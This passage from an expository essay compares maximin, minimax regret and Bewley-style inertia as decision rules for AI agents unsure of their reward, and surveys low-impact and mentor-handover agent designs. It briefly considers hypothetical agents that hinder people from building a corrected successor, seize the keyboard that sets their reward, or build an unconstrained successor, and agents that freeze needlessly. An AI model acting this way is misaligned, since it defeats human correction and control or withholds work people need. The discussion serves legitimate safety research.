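Subtracting the unavoidable loss, p(1 − p), leaves a regret of (q − p)². The rule that minimizes the maximum expected regret uses the tosses, and after n tosses its expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. After 100 tosses that is about 0.002, while always naming 1/2 can have a regret of 0.25. The unavoidable loss from a fair coin has the same effect here as the leak on the shared drive, although it is far too small to call a disaster.

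Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, brought minimax regret to medical and policy choice, where a planner uses the results of a randomised experiment to decide who gets which treatment. His lectures give a simple case. The existing treatment succeeds with a known probability α, and a new one succeeds with an unknown probability β. A trial gives the new treatment to N people, of whom n recover. A rule δ(n) says what fraction of the population will then get the new treatment, and its expected success rate is

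α + (β − α) · E[δ(n)]

Never adopting the new treatment guarantees a success rate of α. Suppose instead that the planner adopts it after at least some trial results, and more often the better the results are. If the new treatment's success rate β is below α but above zero, the trial could go well by luck and lead the planner to adopt the worse treatment, so the expected success rate falls below α. A planner who uses maximin and can't rule out such a β before the trial will therefore never adopt the new treatment, even if all ten thousand patients in the trial recover.

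A rule is dominated if some other rule never does worse and sometimes does better. Manski notes that never adopting the new treatment isn't dominated, so rejecting dominated rules wouldn't exclude it. Never adopting is also more cautious than drug regulators usually are. The US Food and Drug Administration favours the existing treatment by requiring a new drug to pass a one-sided hypothesis test, but a drug that does well enough in trials can pass.

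The regret of a rule is the difference between the two success rates multiplied by the expected fraction of people who get the worse treatment. Manski reports that when β could be anything, the minimax-regret rule is close to adopting the new treatment whenever its success rate in the trial is above α. Even a trial with one patient can make a difference. If α is 1/2, adopting the new treatment only if that patient recovers has a largest regret of 1/16, at β = 1/4 and β = 3/4. Never adopting it has a regret of 1/2 if the new treatment always works.

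### When keeping the status quo is always a maximin choice

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy maker chooses what share of a population gets a new policy, after seeing data with a normal distribution whose mean depends on the unknown state θ. Write W(0, θ) for welfare under the status quo, W(1, θ) for welfare under the new policy, and U(θ) for the second minus the first. The theorem requires at least one state in which the new policy is no better, so that U(θ) ≤ 0, and it also requires that

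inf W(0, θ) over all states = inf W(0, θ) over states with U(θ) ≤ 0

where "inf" is the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach. In words, the status quo must have the same worst case among the states where it is at least as good as the new policy as it has among all states. The theorem says that ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is then a maximin choice.

The proof considers only the states in which the new policy is no better. In those states, giving the new policy to anyone can't raise welfare above the status quo level W(0, θ), whatever the data are. So every rule's worst-case welfare is at most the lowest status quo welfare in those states. By the condition, this is also the lowest status quo welfare across all states, which keeping the status quo guarantees. Manski's trial is a special case, because welfare under the existing treatment is α in every state.

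The theorem shows that keeping the status quo is a maximin choice, but not necessarily the only one. If status quo welfare has no lower limit in the states where the new policy is no better, both policies could be arbitrarily bad. The proof's upper bound on every rule's worst case is then minus infinity, so all rules tie, and the same inequality that can lead to inaction leads to indifference.

The same argument applies to the shared drive, with reward hypotheses in place of states and the owner's answers in place of the trial. Suppose the agent asks the owner whether tidiness or a full record matters more, and the answer is right 99% of the time under both r1 and r2. One policy is to carry out plan A if the owner says "tidiness" and otherwise do nothing. Under r2, the owner wrongly says "tidiness" 1% of the time, so the policy's expected value relative to the null action is −0.04. A maximin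 agent therefore does nothing, whatever the owner says. The largest regret of this policy is only 0.1, compared with 4 for carrying out plan A without asking, so a minimax-regret agent would ask and act on the answer.

Hard evidence, unlike a noisy answer, can remove a hypothesis from the admitted set. But most of what people say and do is only a fallible sign of what they want, so a maximin agent that waits to exclude every hypothesis favouring the null action may wait for ever.

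Minimax regret also ignores evidence in some problems, and Parmigiani and Sadler have debated how often each rule does so. Montiel Olea and colleagues think this is a greater concern for maximin in realistic problems.

### Whether a maximin agent can learn

Defenders of maximin can reply that Savage's examples are special, and that a maximin agent uses evidence in other problems. Suppose there are two reward hypotheses and three outcomes, and that before choosing, the agent will see a signal that points to the true hypothesis 75% of the time.

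| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the signal | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Maximin picks the compromise when the agent has no signal. An agent with the signal can choose outcome 1 when the signal points to hypothesis 1 and outcome 2 when it points to hypothesis 2. This policy is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either hypothesis, so maximin selects it. Maximin would follow any signal that is right more than 60% of the time. The agent has learned about its reward function without assigning probabilities to the two hypotheses.

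The example is a good answer to the claim that maximin always ignores evidence. But the best attainable value is 5 under both hypotheses, so maximin and regret must agree, and the example gives no reason to prefer maximin. The agent must also stick to its plan, as with the coin toss between surgery and a drug, because applying maximin again after the signal would lead it back to the compromise.

What separates this case from Savage's is how much the agent could guarantee if it knew the truth. An agent that will learn the true hypothesis for certain can guarantee

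minᵣ maxₓ r(x)

which is the best attainable value under the least favourable hypothesis. No evidence can raise the guarantee above this figure. If the figure is higher than what the agent can guarantee without evidence, then sufficiently reliable evidence will raise the guarantee (at least for finite tables like these). If the two are equal, no evidence helps. The next table compares them for the examples so far, allowing the agent to randomise.

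| Example | Guarantee without evidence | Guarantee if the truth is known |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Predicting a coin | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| New treatment, with α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shared drive, original values | −100 | −100 |
| Shared drive, measured from doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two outcomes and a compromise | 3 | 5 |
| Surgery or a drug, measured from doing nothing | 3 | 10 |
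| Separate disasters, original values | −50 | 0 |
| Separate disasters, measured from doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

In each of Savage's examples, one state is so unfavourable that even the best act there gains no more than the agent can already guarantee. A shared disaster is an extreme case. The hospital agent choosing between surgery and a drug is not in this position, because under each hypothesis the better treatment gains 10, and the agent can guarantee only 3. A 75% reliable signal would raise that guarantee to 6.5.

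The last two rows show that the reference point also affects learning. On the original scale, an agent facing separate disasters has good reason to ask the patient. When outcomes are measured from doing nothing, it has no reason to ask, because under one hypothesis not operating is already the best option. In general, once the null action is worth zero under every hypothesis, evidence can help a maximin agent only if every admitted hypothesis favours some other option over doing nothing. An agent that reorganises other people's files will very likely admit at least one hypothesis under which it should leave them alone, and that is enough to make asking pointless.

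A general theorem about learning by agents that consider worst cases also applies when an agent's actions don't affect what it observes, as with a forecaster. The agent has several models of its environment, each a set of probability distributions over future observations. It gives each model a weight, then chooses the policy whose worst-case rewards within each model have the highest weighted average. If the true distribution belongs to a model with positive weight, then with probability 1 the agent eventually does at least as well as that model alone could guarantee from that point on, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero relative to the rewards still to come.

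The proof uses the minimax theorem to replace all the rival models with a single distribution, the least favourable one. As observations come in, either this distribution's predictions converge with the true ones and it does no harm, or the observations become less and less likely under it relative to the truth and it has less and less influence.

This theorem doesn't answer Savage's objection, because the agent averages over its models and is pessimistic only within them. If the ladder's two states were separate models with equal weight, the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian and would follow the 90% reliable test. If both states belonged to one model, it would throw the ladder away as before. The theorem also assumes a known reward that depends only on the agent's own actions and observations, so the agent always knows how well it is doing. An agent with an admitted set of reward hypotheses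 has no weights to update and may never learn which hypothesis was right.

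## The case for an agent that acts only when no hypothesis objects

Minimax regret treats ten points of missed benefit and ten points of damage as the same loss. Some designers would rather have an agent that does nothing when its reward hypotheses disagree. Their main argument is that people can usually make up for a delay but often can't undo damage.

On the shared drive, doing nothing has a regret of 10 under r1, the tidiness hypothesis, but that figure assumes that nobody ever tidies the drive. Suppose the agent stops, the owner looks into it within a week, and the work goes ahead if the owner wants it. The loss under r1 is then one more week of clutter, say 0.2 points. Plan A still loses 4 points under r2, because nobody can restore the drafts it deletes. The maximum regret of waiting is now 0.2, so minimax regret recommends it too. The argument for pausing therefore doesn't depend on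 maximin's indifference to missed gains, as long as the pause is temporary.

Liaw and Plaut (2025) build this asymmetry into a model in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, an agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining unnecessarily therefore forgoes at most 1. Liaw and Plaut justify the uneven range by saying that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings unlimited benefit.

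They prove that under some conditions, any algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, has infinite expected regret. In the proof, the reward for acting falls steadily as inputs get further from the familiar ones, and the inputs are so spread out that their average distance from the familiar ones is infinite. Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action at least once.

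A cautious agent can still learn in this model, because similar inputs have similar rewards and acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this. Abstaining reveals nothing about what acting would have earned, so an agent that always abstains never gets evidence that it should act.

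A pause also gives the owner information. When the agent stops, the owner learns that at least one admitted hypothesis ranks the plan below doing nothing, and can then find out which one and either confirm it or remove it from the set. A maximin agent may see no benefit in asking a question, but the owner only needs to notice that it has stopped. The agent does have to record which hypothesis made it stop. It also has to act at least some of the time, because if it stops on every task, the owner learns nothing about the current one.

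### A guarantee for every hypothesis in the set

One design for a low-impact AI system follows this reasoning. The designer chooses a set V of reward hypotheses and sets the zero of each one so that shutting down immediately has an expected value of zero. Write O for the information the designer gives the agent, X for the outcome and π for a policy. The agent chooses

max over π of min over v in V of E[v(X) | O, π]

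where E[v(X) | O, shut down] = 0 for every v in V

This is maximin with the null action as the reference point. The zero belongs to an expected value because the agent can't fully predict what happens after it shuts down. Shutting down is always available and has a worst expected value of zero, so the policy π\* that the agent chooses satisfies

E[v(X) | O, π\*] ≥ E[v(X) | O, shut down] for every v in V

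Given what the agent knows, its policy is at least as good in expectation as shutting down, whichever admitted hypothesis is true. This guarantee is about averages, so it doesn't rule out disasters. A gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 90 has an expected gain of 0.09, so the agent may take it.

The guarantee protects the owner only if three conditions hold. First, V must contain the owner's true reward function, or functions whose weighted sum, with positive weights, equals it. If a policy loses under none of the functions, it can't lose under such a sum. Adding a mistaken function to V may make the agent less useful, but the guarantee still holds for all the others. Leaving out the true function can remove the owner's protection altogether. A designer who cares mainly about safety should therefore include any function that might be right.

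In the extreme case, an agent following this policy can only shut down, for instance because V contains both a function and its opposite. Supporters of the design can accept this result, because an agent that shuts down at once is useless but does no harm relative to a baseline of shutting down. Whether that baseline is the right one depends on what happens when the agent does nothing.

Second, the agent must know what the people around it know. Suppose a plan deletes old drafts that the agent is 99% sure someone has backed up. Under r2, the plan gains 0.5 if there is a backup, because the record becomes easier to search, and loses 20 if there isn't. The agent calculates an expected gain of about 0.3, but an owner who knows that last night's backup failed would calculate a loss of 20. Nobody can write down everything they remember, so the agent will always lack some of what people know.

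Third, the agent must correctly estimate what would happen if it shut down. This can depend on very hard questions, such as whether people would build a better AI system without it. If the agent's estimate is 5 points too low under the true reward function, a plan that does 3 points of harm looks like a gain of 2.

Meeting the second condition can also make it harder for the agent to learn what the owner wants. The owner's answer is evidence about the reward function only if its probability differs between hypotheses. The more the agent already knows about the owner, the more accurately it may predict the answer without knowing which hypothesis is true. In the extreme case, the answer is equally likely under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing about V from it. Giving the agent less information would leave it more to learn but weaken the guarantee.

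### When the set contains a mistake

Besides making the agent too cautious, a mistaken function in V might lead it to interfere with people's attempts to correct the mistake. Suppose the agent predicts that people will discover the mistake and build a successor that ignores the function. The successor would do badly by that function, so the agent might have a reason to stop people from building it, or to get them to include the function in it.

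The usual reply is that the status quo already includes people building the successor. That future has a value of zero under the mistaken function too, so the agent can avoid a loss without preventing it. This answers only part of the objection, because a maximin agent tries to raise its worst gain above zero, and interfering with the successor might be one way to do so. Any interference that harms the owner must bring gains that make up for it under the true function, but the owner has this protection only if V contains that function.

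Another worry is that one reward function could take up most of the agent's effort. Even when every function assigns zero to the status quo, some are harder to improve than others. Suppose the agent has 11 hours, and can spend each hour gaining either 1 point under one hypothesis or 0.1 points under another. Maximin makes the two gains equal, so the agent spends 1 hour on the first and 10 on the second. If the second hypothesis is wrong, the agent has wasted 10 of its 11 hours.

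### Bewley's theory of staying put

Economists have a similar rule for people who don't know the probabilities. Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* makes this distinction rigorous by changing Savage's theory. It drops the *completeness* assumption, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. It then adds an assumption of *inertia*, which says that there is a status quo and that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo.

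*Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) describes a person with a set of probability distributions who leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under all of them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. A bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't has an expected payoff between −$2 and $2, so they decline it. They decline the opposite bet for the same reason. If the first bet's prize rises to $20, its expected payoff is at least $2 and they accept.

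Write n for the status quo, u for the person's payoff function and P for the set of probability distributions. The person may move to option a only if

Eₚ[u(a)] > Eₚ[u(n)] for every p in P

Bewley's person follows the same unanimity condition as the low-impact agent, but applies it across many probability distributions with one payoff function, instead of across many reward functions with one distribution.

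Bewley's rule needs two justifications, one for incomplete preferences and one for inertia. Hill (2018) lists Bewley among those who reject completeness on normative grounds, meaning that a reasonable person may have no preference between two options. Someone who can't say whether rain is more likely than not has little basis for ranking the $10 bet against no bet. But incomplete preferences don't determine what a person should do, and the person might still swap what they have for something they can't compare with it. The inertia assumption rules out such swaps. *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of the theory, treats defending the rationality of inertia as a central problem and offers three precise versions of the assumption.

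This gives supporters of inaction a better answer to the complaint that maximin depends on an arbitrary zero. Bewley's rule compares two options under one distribution at a time, so it needs no common zero or unit across the set. The person isn't assuming the worst, but simply has no sufficient reason to move. (If several alternatives meet the condition, the rule may not choose between them.)

However, inertia doesn't explain why doing nothing should count as the status quo. If the person already holds the $10 bet on rain, giving it up also has an expected payoff between −$2 and $2, so they keep it. Likewise, if an agent halfway through plan A treats "carry on deleting" as the status quo, inertia keeps it deleting. The argument from irreversibility does favour stopping, because the agent can resume deleting files later but can't restore them.

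### Handing over instead of freezing

Stopping isn't always safe, and an agent that has to stop often may be of little use. Another approach is to let a trusted person or program, called a *mentor*, choose the action when the agent is too uncertain.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design such an agent for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent has a probability distribution over world-models, which predict its observations and rewards. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. A higher β admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

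The agent hands control to the mentor in two situations. The first is when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. A shared disaster produces this same tie under maximin, but here the tie makes the agent call for help. The second is when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent. The agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and hands over control if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin.

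Because the world-models include rewards, they can imply different goals for the agent. In Cohen and Hutter's example, reward in one model is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard is excellent under the first model and presumably terrible under the second, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the keyboard alone. They present this as an informal argument and don't claim that it settles the matter.

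Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, perhaps a catastrophe that the designers can't describe. One of the agent's models matches the true world-model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens, so this model's probability relative to the true one never falls. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, and any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a policy with a better worst case or, if there is none, calls the mentor.

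If w is the copy's prior probability, the chance that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. The designers don't have to specify E, but the agent's models must include a program that can detect it.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that pessimism doesn't make the agent worse than its mentor in the long run. With probability 1, the value of its policy is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it calls the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

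These results assume that the agent gives positive prior probability to the true world and to the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable unless the class of models is very simple.

### Later versions of the pessimistic agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a simpler one. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent maximises expected value and hands over control whenever the best value it predicts is −1 or less. If L is 99, a 2% chance of getting −99 for ever is enough to make it hand over, because even if it otherwise gets the maximum reward of 1, the expected value is 0.98 −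 1.98 = −1.

The agent also explores by following a randomly chosen mentor, but does so less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it performs at least nearly as well as the best mentor, except on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Their upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows roughly in proportion to L.

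The agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it can't be the first to reach a beneficial outcome that its mentors could never achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor that lacks its constraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop. And the agent isn't computable, so any practical version would have to approximate it.

An agent can also imitate its mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends keeping a trained agent close to a pessimistic imitator, one that with high probability never makes an action more likely than the mentor would. Suppose one plausible model of the mentor gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. A pessimistic imitator can take the lower figure for each action, 60% and 10%, and ask for help with the remaining 30%. If both models gave the same probabilities, it wouldn't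 need to ask.

In all of these designs, a far-fetched hypothesis could stop the agent too often. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem using a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If all the theories are equally plausible, it is safest to listen to the member who predicts the highest probability of harm. If some are more plausible than others, the agent can multiply each theory's probability by its predicted probability of harm and use the theory with the highest product. A 30% likely theory that predicts a 20% chance of harm then outweighs a 0.1% likely theory that predicts a 90% chance.

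Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the probability of harm predicted by the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also requires probabilities over the theories, which a bare set of admitted hypotheses doesn't include.

### How much help the agent needs

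Handing over to the mentor is practical only if the mentor doesn't have to do most of the work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that never observes its payoffs and learns only from what the mentor does, much like an agent that can't observe its true reward. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

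The result is much better if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn a high reward in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, though learning becomes much slower as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows.

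The mentor can show the agent that an unfamiliar action is safe without the agent having to try it, which neither maximin nor inertia can do. But the mentor has to be available to answer. Liaw and Plaut study agents without mentors partly because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor, and an agent waiting for help still has to behave safely until it arrives.

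## When regret also ties or recommends inaction

Minimax regret ignores the leak on the shared drive because none of the agent's options could have prevented it. But it counts the full loss from a disaster that some option would have avoided. If every option risks such a disaster, minimax regret can also produce a tie or recommend doing nothing.

### Ties between avoidable disasters

Suppose the admitted set contains v and its opposite, −v, and that acting gains 10 under v and loses 10 under −v.

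| | v | −v | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Act | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret ranks the options equally, because doing nothing forgoes 10 under v and acting loses 10 under −v. Minimax regret would recommend acting if acting lost less than 10 under −v, and doing nothing if it lost more.

Adding the option of doing nothing can turn the tie into inaction. Suppose an agent can turn the office heating up or down and doesn't know which the staff would like. The right change gains 10 and the wrong one loses 10. Either change has a maximum regret of 20, the difference between those outcomes. Leaving the heating alone has a maximum regret of 10. Tossing a coin between up and down has an expected regret of 10 whichever the staff prefer, so it is no improvement, and doing nothing seems reasonable here.

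With separate disasters, both rules tie. In the next table, each option costs 50 under its own hypothesis and nothing under the others.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Option 1 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 50 |

The best available value is 0 in every column, so maximin and minimax regret rank the options the same way. Regret discounts a disaster only when no option could have avoided it, and here another option would have avoided each one.

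The general condition for a tie resembles the one for maximin. Let D be the widest gap between the best and worst options under any single hypothesis. No regret can exceed D, so all the options tie if each option falls D short of the best one under some hypothesis.

*Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2025) proves that this tie occurs when a policy maker must choose a treatment without informative data. Each treatment could give everyone the worst outcome while all the others give everyone the best. Choosing each option with equal probability breaks the tie and, in the table above, lowers the largest regret from 50 to about 16.7. If there were also hypotheses under which only one option avoided the disaster, random choice would still lower the largest regret to about 33.3.

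When options tie, whoever supplies the evidence can gain power over the decision. Rosenthal imagines a researcher who reports data truthfully but chooses what to leave out. In one example, the average outcome in the full data is 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it. If the researcher leaves out one patient characteristic, the worst-case averages become 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, so a policy maker using maximin treats everyone. Rosenthal proves that the researcher can get any option accepted if and only if all options have the same worst case before any evidence comes in. In treatment problems, a policy maker using minimax regret has the same weakness unless they are willing to randomise, and Rosenthal says real policy makers don't usually randomise.

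### How the unit decides the answer

Minimax regret still depends on the unit of each hypothesis. If we multiply every value under r2, the full-record hypothesis, by a positive number k, the largest regrets on the shared drive become 10 for doing nothing, 4k for plan A, and the larger of 6 and k for plan B.

| Value of k | Minimax regret recommends |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Plan A |
| Between 1.5 and 10 | Plan B |
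| Above 10 | Do nothing |

Plans A and B tie when k is 1.5, and plan B ties with doing nothing when k is 10. The owner's preferences don't determine k, so a designer who prefers regret because maximin depends on an arbitrary zero still has to justify the choice of unit.

One could rescale each hypothesis so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. This is equivalent to setting k to 2.5, so the agent would follow plan B. But the scale would then depend on which options are available, and a trivial hypothesis would have as much influence as a serious one.

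Randomising makes the agent's choice less sensitive to k. When k is above 6, the agent's best mixture is to follow plan B with probability 10/(k + 4) and otherwise do nothing. If k is 16, for example, the agent follows plan B half the time. The probability of acting falls as k grows but never reaches zero, because acting reduces the regret under r1.

### How an option can matter without being chosen

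Suppose the agent finds that it could also follow plan C, which is to recover every file ever deleted from the drive. This would make the drive far messier but improve the record, so it is worth −20 under r1, 8 under r2 and −100 under r3.

| | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Regret under r3 | Largest regret | Largest regret without plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
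| Plan A | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Plan B | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Plan C | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | n/a |

The agent doesn't choose plan C, but it switches from plan A to plan B. Plan A now ranks below even doing nothing, although plan A itself hasn't changed.

This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason in 1954, according to lecture slides from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London. Maximin satisfies the principle, because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on the other options.

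*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any option that is best under at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. On the drive, doing nothing is best under r2. If plan C is replaced with an option worth −100 under r1, 20 under r2 and −100 under r3, the largest regrets become 20 for doing nothing, 24 for plan A and 21 for plan B, so the agent does nothing. The paper also proves that any rule based on regrets violates the principle, unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

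Adding an ordinary option can change how the regret rule ranks the existing ones. In an example from *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), a delivery robot can carry on or check the goods, and the rule favours checking. Adding a third option, with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, makes the rule favour carrying on over checking.

Defenders of regret can reply that plan C is relevant because it would let the agent do 8 points of good under r2, so ignoring that hypothesis would forgo more good. The effect is also limited, since a new option can change the regrets of existing options only if it beats all of them under some hypothesis. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) accordingly restricts the principle to new options that are never strictly the best, and uses this weaker version as one of the axioms for a form of minimax regret.

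Regret also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which maximin violates. Roughly, independence means that a chance that something else will happen whatever the agent chooses shouldn't affect the choice. Stoye (2011) finds that this is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a scheduled script will run on the drive instead of whatever the agent chooses. Compared with doing nothing, the script is worth −20 under r1, 20 under r2 and 0 under r3. On the same scale, the lowest expected values are now −10 for doing nothing, −5 for plan A and −8 for plan B. Maximin switches from doing nothing to plan A because of a script that the agent can't influence. Every regret halves, so minimax regret still picks plan A.

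Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing which principle to give up. Menu dependence seems more awkward for an agent that thinks up its own plans, since its choice may depend on how long it has searched. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it isn't clear whether the menu should include opportunities the agent has already passed up. If the backups needed for plan C expire overnight, an agent that drops plan C from its menu will switch from plan B to plan A in the morning, even though it has learned nothing new about the owner. Halpern and Leung characterise when an agent that keeps such options on the menu will stick to its plans.

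### Evidence that minimax regret ignores

Savage thought that only maximin could make someone disregard extensive evidence. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives a counterexample in which minimax regret does this and maximin doesn't. He then proves a more general result for problems with two final acts and finitely many states. For every payoff table with at least three states, some experiment leaves the minimax rule ultra-pessimistic in Savage's sense, even if the table contains regrets.

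A small table shows how this can happen.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | 10 | −10 | 5 |

With no evidence, an agent that minimizes its maximum regret tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act. Its regret is then 5 under hypotheses 1 and 2 and 2.5 under hypothesis 3. Suppose a test shows only whether hypothesis 3 is true. The agent could act when it is true, which would remove the regret of 2.5. But the test can't separate hypotheses 1 and 2, so the maximum regret stays at 5 and the test has no value to the agent. An agent that maximized expected reward, and gave the three hypotheses probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, would do nothing without the test and act if the test confirmed hypothesis 3, so the test would be worth 1.5 to it.

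Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that minimax regret is less vulnerable than this suggests. In some problems, no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, but one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret agent would value. In the table above, a test that revealed the true hypothesis would lower the largest regret from 5 to 0. A maximin agent would gain nothing from the test, because it can already guarantee 0 and no action does better than 0 under hypothesis 2.

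Sadler adds that a Bayesian would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. They would refuse whenever the evidence was too weak to change their choice. Savage was wrong to think minimax regret was immune to the problem, but Sadler's comparison still favours it over maximin.

Another objection is that regret is poorly suited to learning over many rounds. The closest standard problem is the *adversarial bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options while an opponent sets the payoffs. The agent's regret is how much less it earns than it would have by always picking the single option that turned out best, and good algorithms bring the average regret per round toward zero. But when actions also change the agent's situation, as in most reinforcement learning, guaranteeing low regret against such an opponent can require an impractical amount of data.

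Even in the bandit problem, standard regret assumes that the payoffs would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when the opponent adapts, as an attacker does to a computer system's defences. An owner adapts too, and may change the next instruction after seeing the agent delete a folder. The paper uses *policy regret*, which compares the agent's result with the one it would have had by following one fixed policy from the start, and gives algorithms with guarantees for some such games. The objection therefore applies more to standard regret than to regret in general.

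*Weighted Sets of Probabilities* also takes account of evidence, by multiplying the regrets under each hypothesis by a weight that falls if the hypothesis predicts the evidence badly. Suppose the delivery robot thinks that either 1 or 10 of its 1,000 items are broken, and finds that the first 100 are fine. The probability of this was 0.9 if 1 item is broken and about 0.35 if 10 are, so the 10-item hypothesis now has about 39% of the weight of the 1-item hypothesis. Once the robot has seen 991 good items, the 10-item hypothesis has no weight. Weighting reward hypotheses in this way works only if each one predicts what the owner will say or do.

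### When every rule is optimal

A designer who worries about bad results might tell an agent to raise the median outcome, or the 10th percentile, instead of the average. Guggenberger and colleagues show that minimax regret can then leave every decision rule tied. In their problem, a doctor has data on two treatments, whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For any percentile strictly between 0 and 100, every rule for using the data has a maximum regret of 1, the highest possible.

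Suppose one treatment cures 55% of patients and the other cures nobody, and a cure counts as 1 and no cure as 0. The median outcome of the better treatment is 1. If the doctor chooses between them by tossing a coin, 27.5% of patients recover, so the median is 0 and the regret is 1. The regret would be 0.275 if it were measured by the average outcome instead.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because a sample can occasionally mislead the doctor, whatever the rule. If the better treatment cures just over half its patients, even a small chance of prescribing the other one can lower the overall cure rate below half. The median then drops from 1 to 0.

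In a variant of the problem, the doctor already knows the relevant percentile for the existing treatment and has data only on a new one. If its value is above 1/2, the only minimax-regret rule is never to use the new treatment, regardless of the data. If it is below 1/2, always using the new treatment is optimal, and if it is exactly 1/2, every rule ties. Minimax regret can therefore also lead to the inaction that critics associate with maximin, but only because the goal is a percentile.

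With average outcomes, minimax regret can still leave many rules tied for best. Montiel Olea and colleagues study policy makers for whom even unlimited data might not reveal whether a new policy is better. In their main example, a government looks at estimates of the policy's effect in other countries and assumes that similar countries have similar effects. If the effect in the most similar country could differ from the effect in the government's own country by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of the similar country's estimate, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret.

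One such rule increases the share of people who get the new policy linearly with the estimate, and another follows a smooth curve. With figures based on a real application, when the estimate is 20, the first rule gives the policy to everyone and the second gives it to about 92%. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal.

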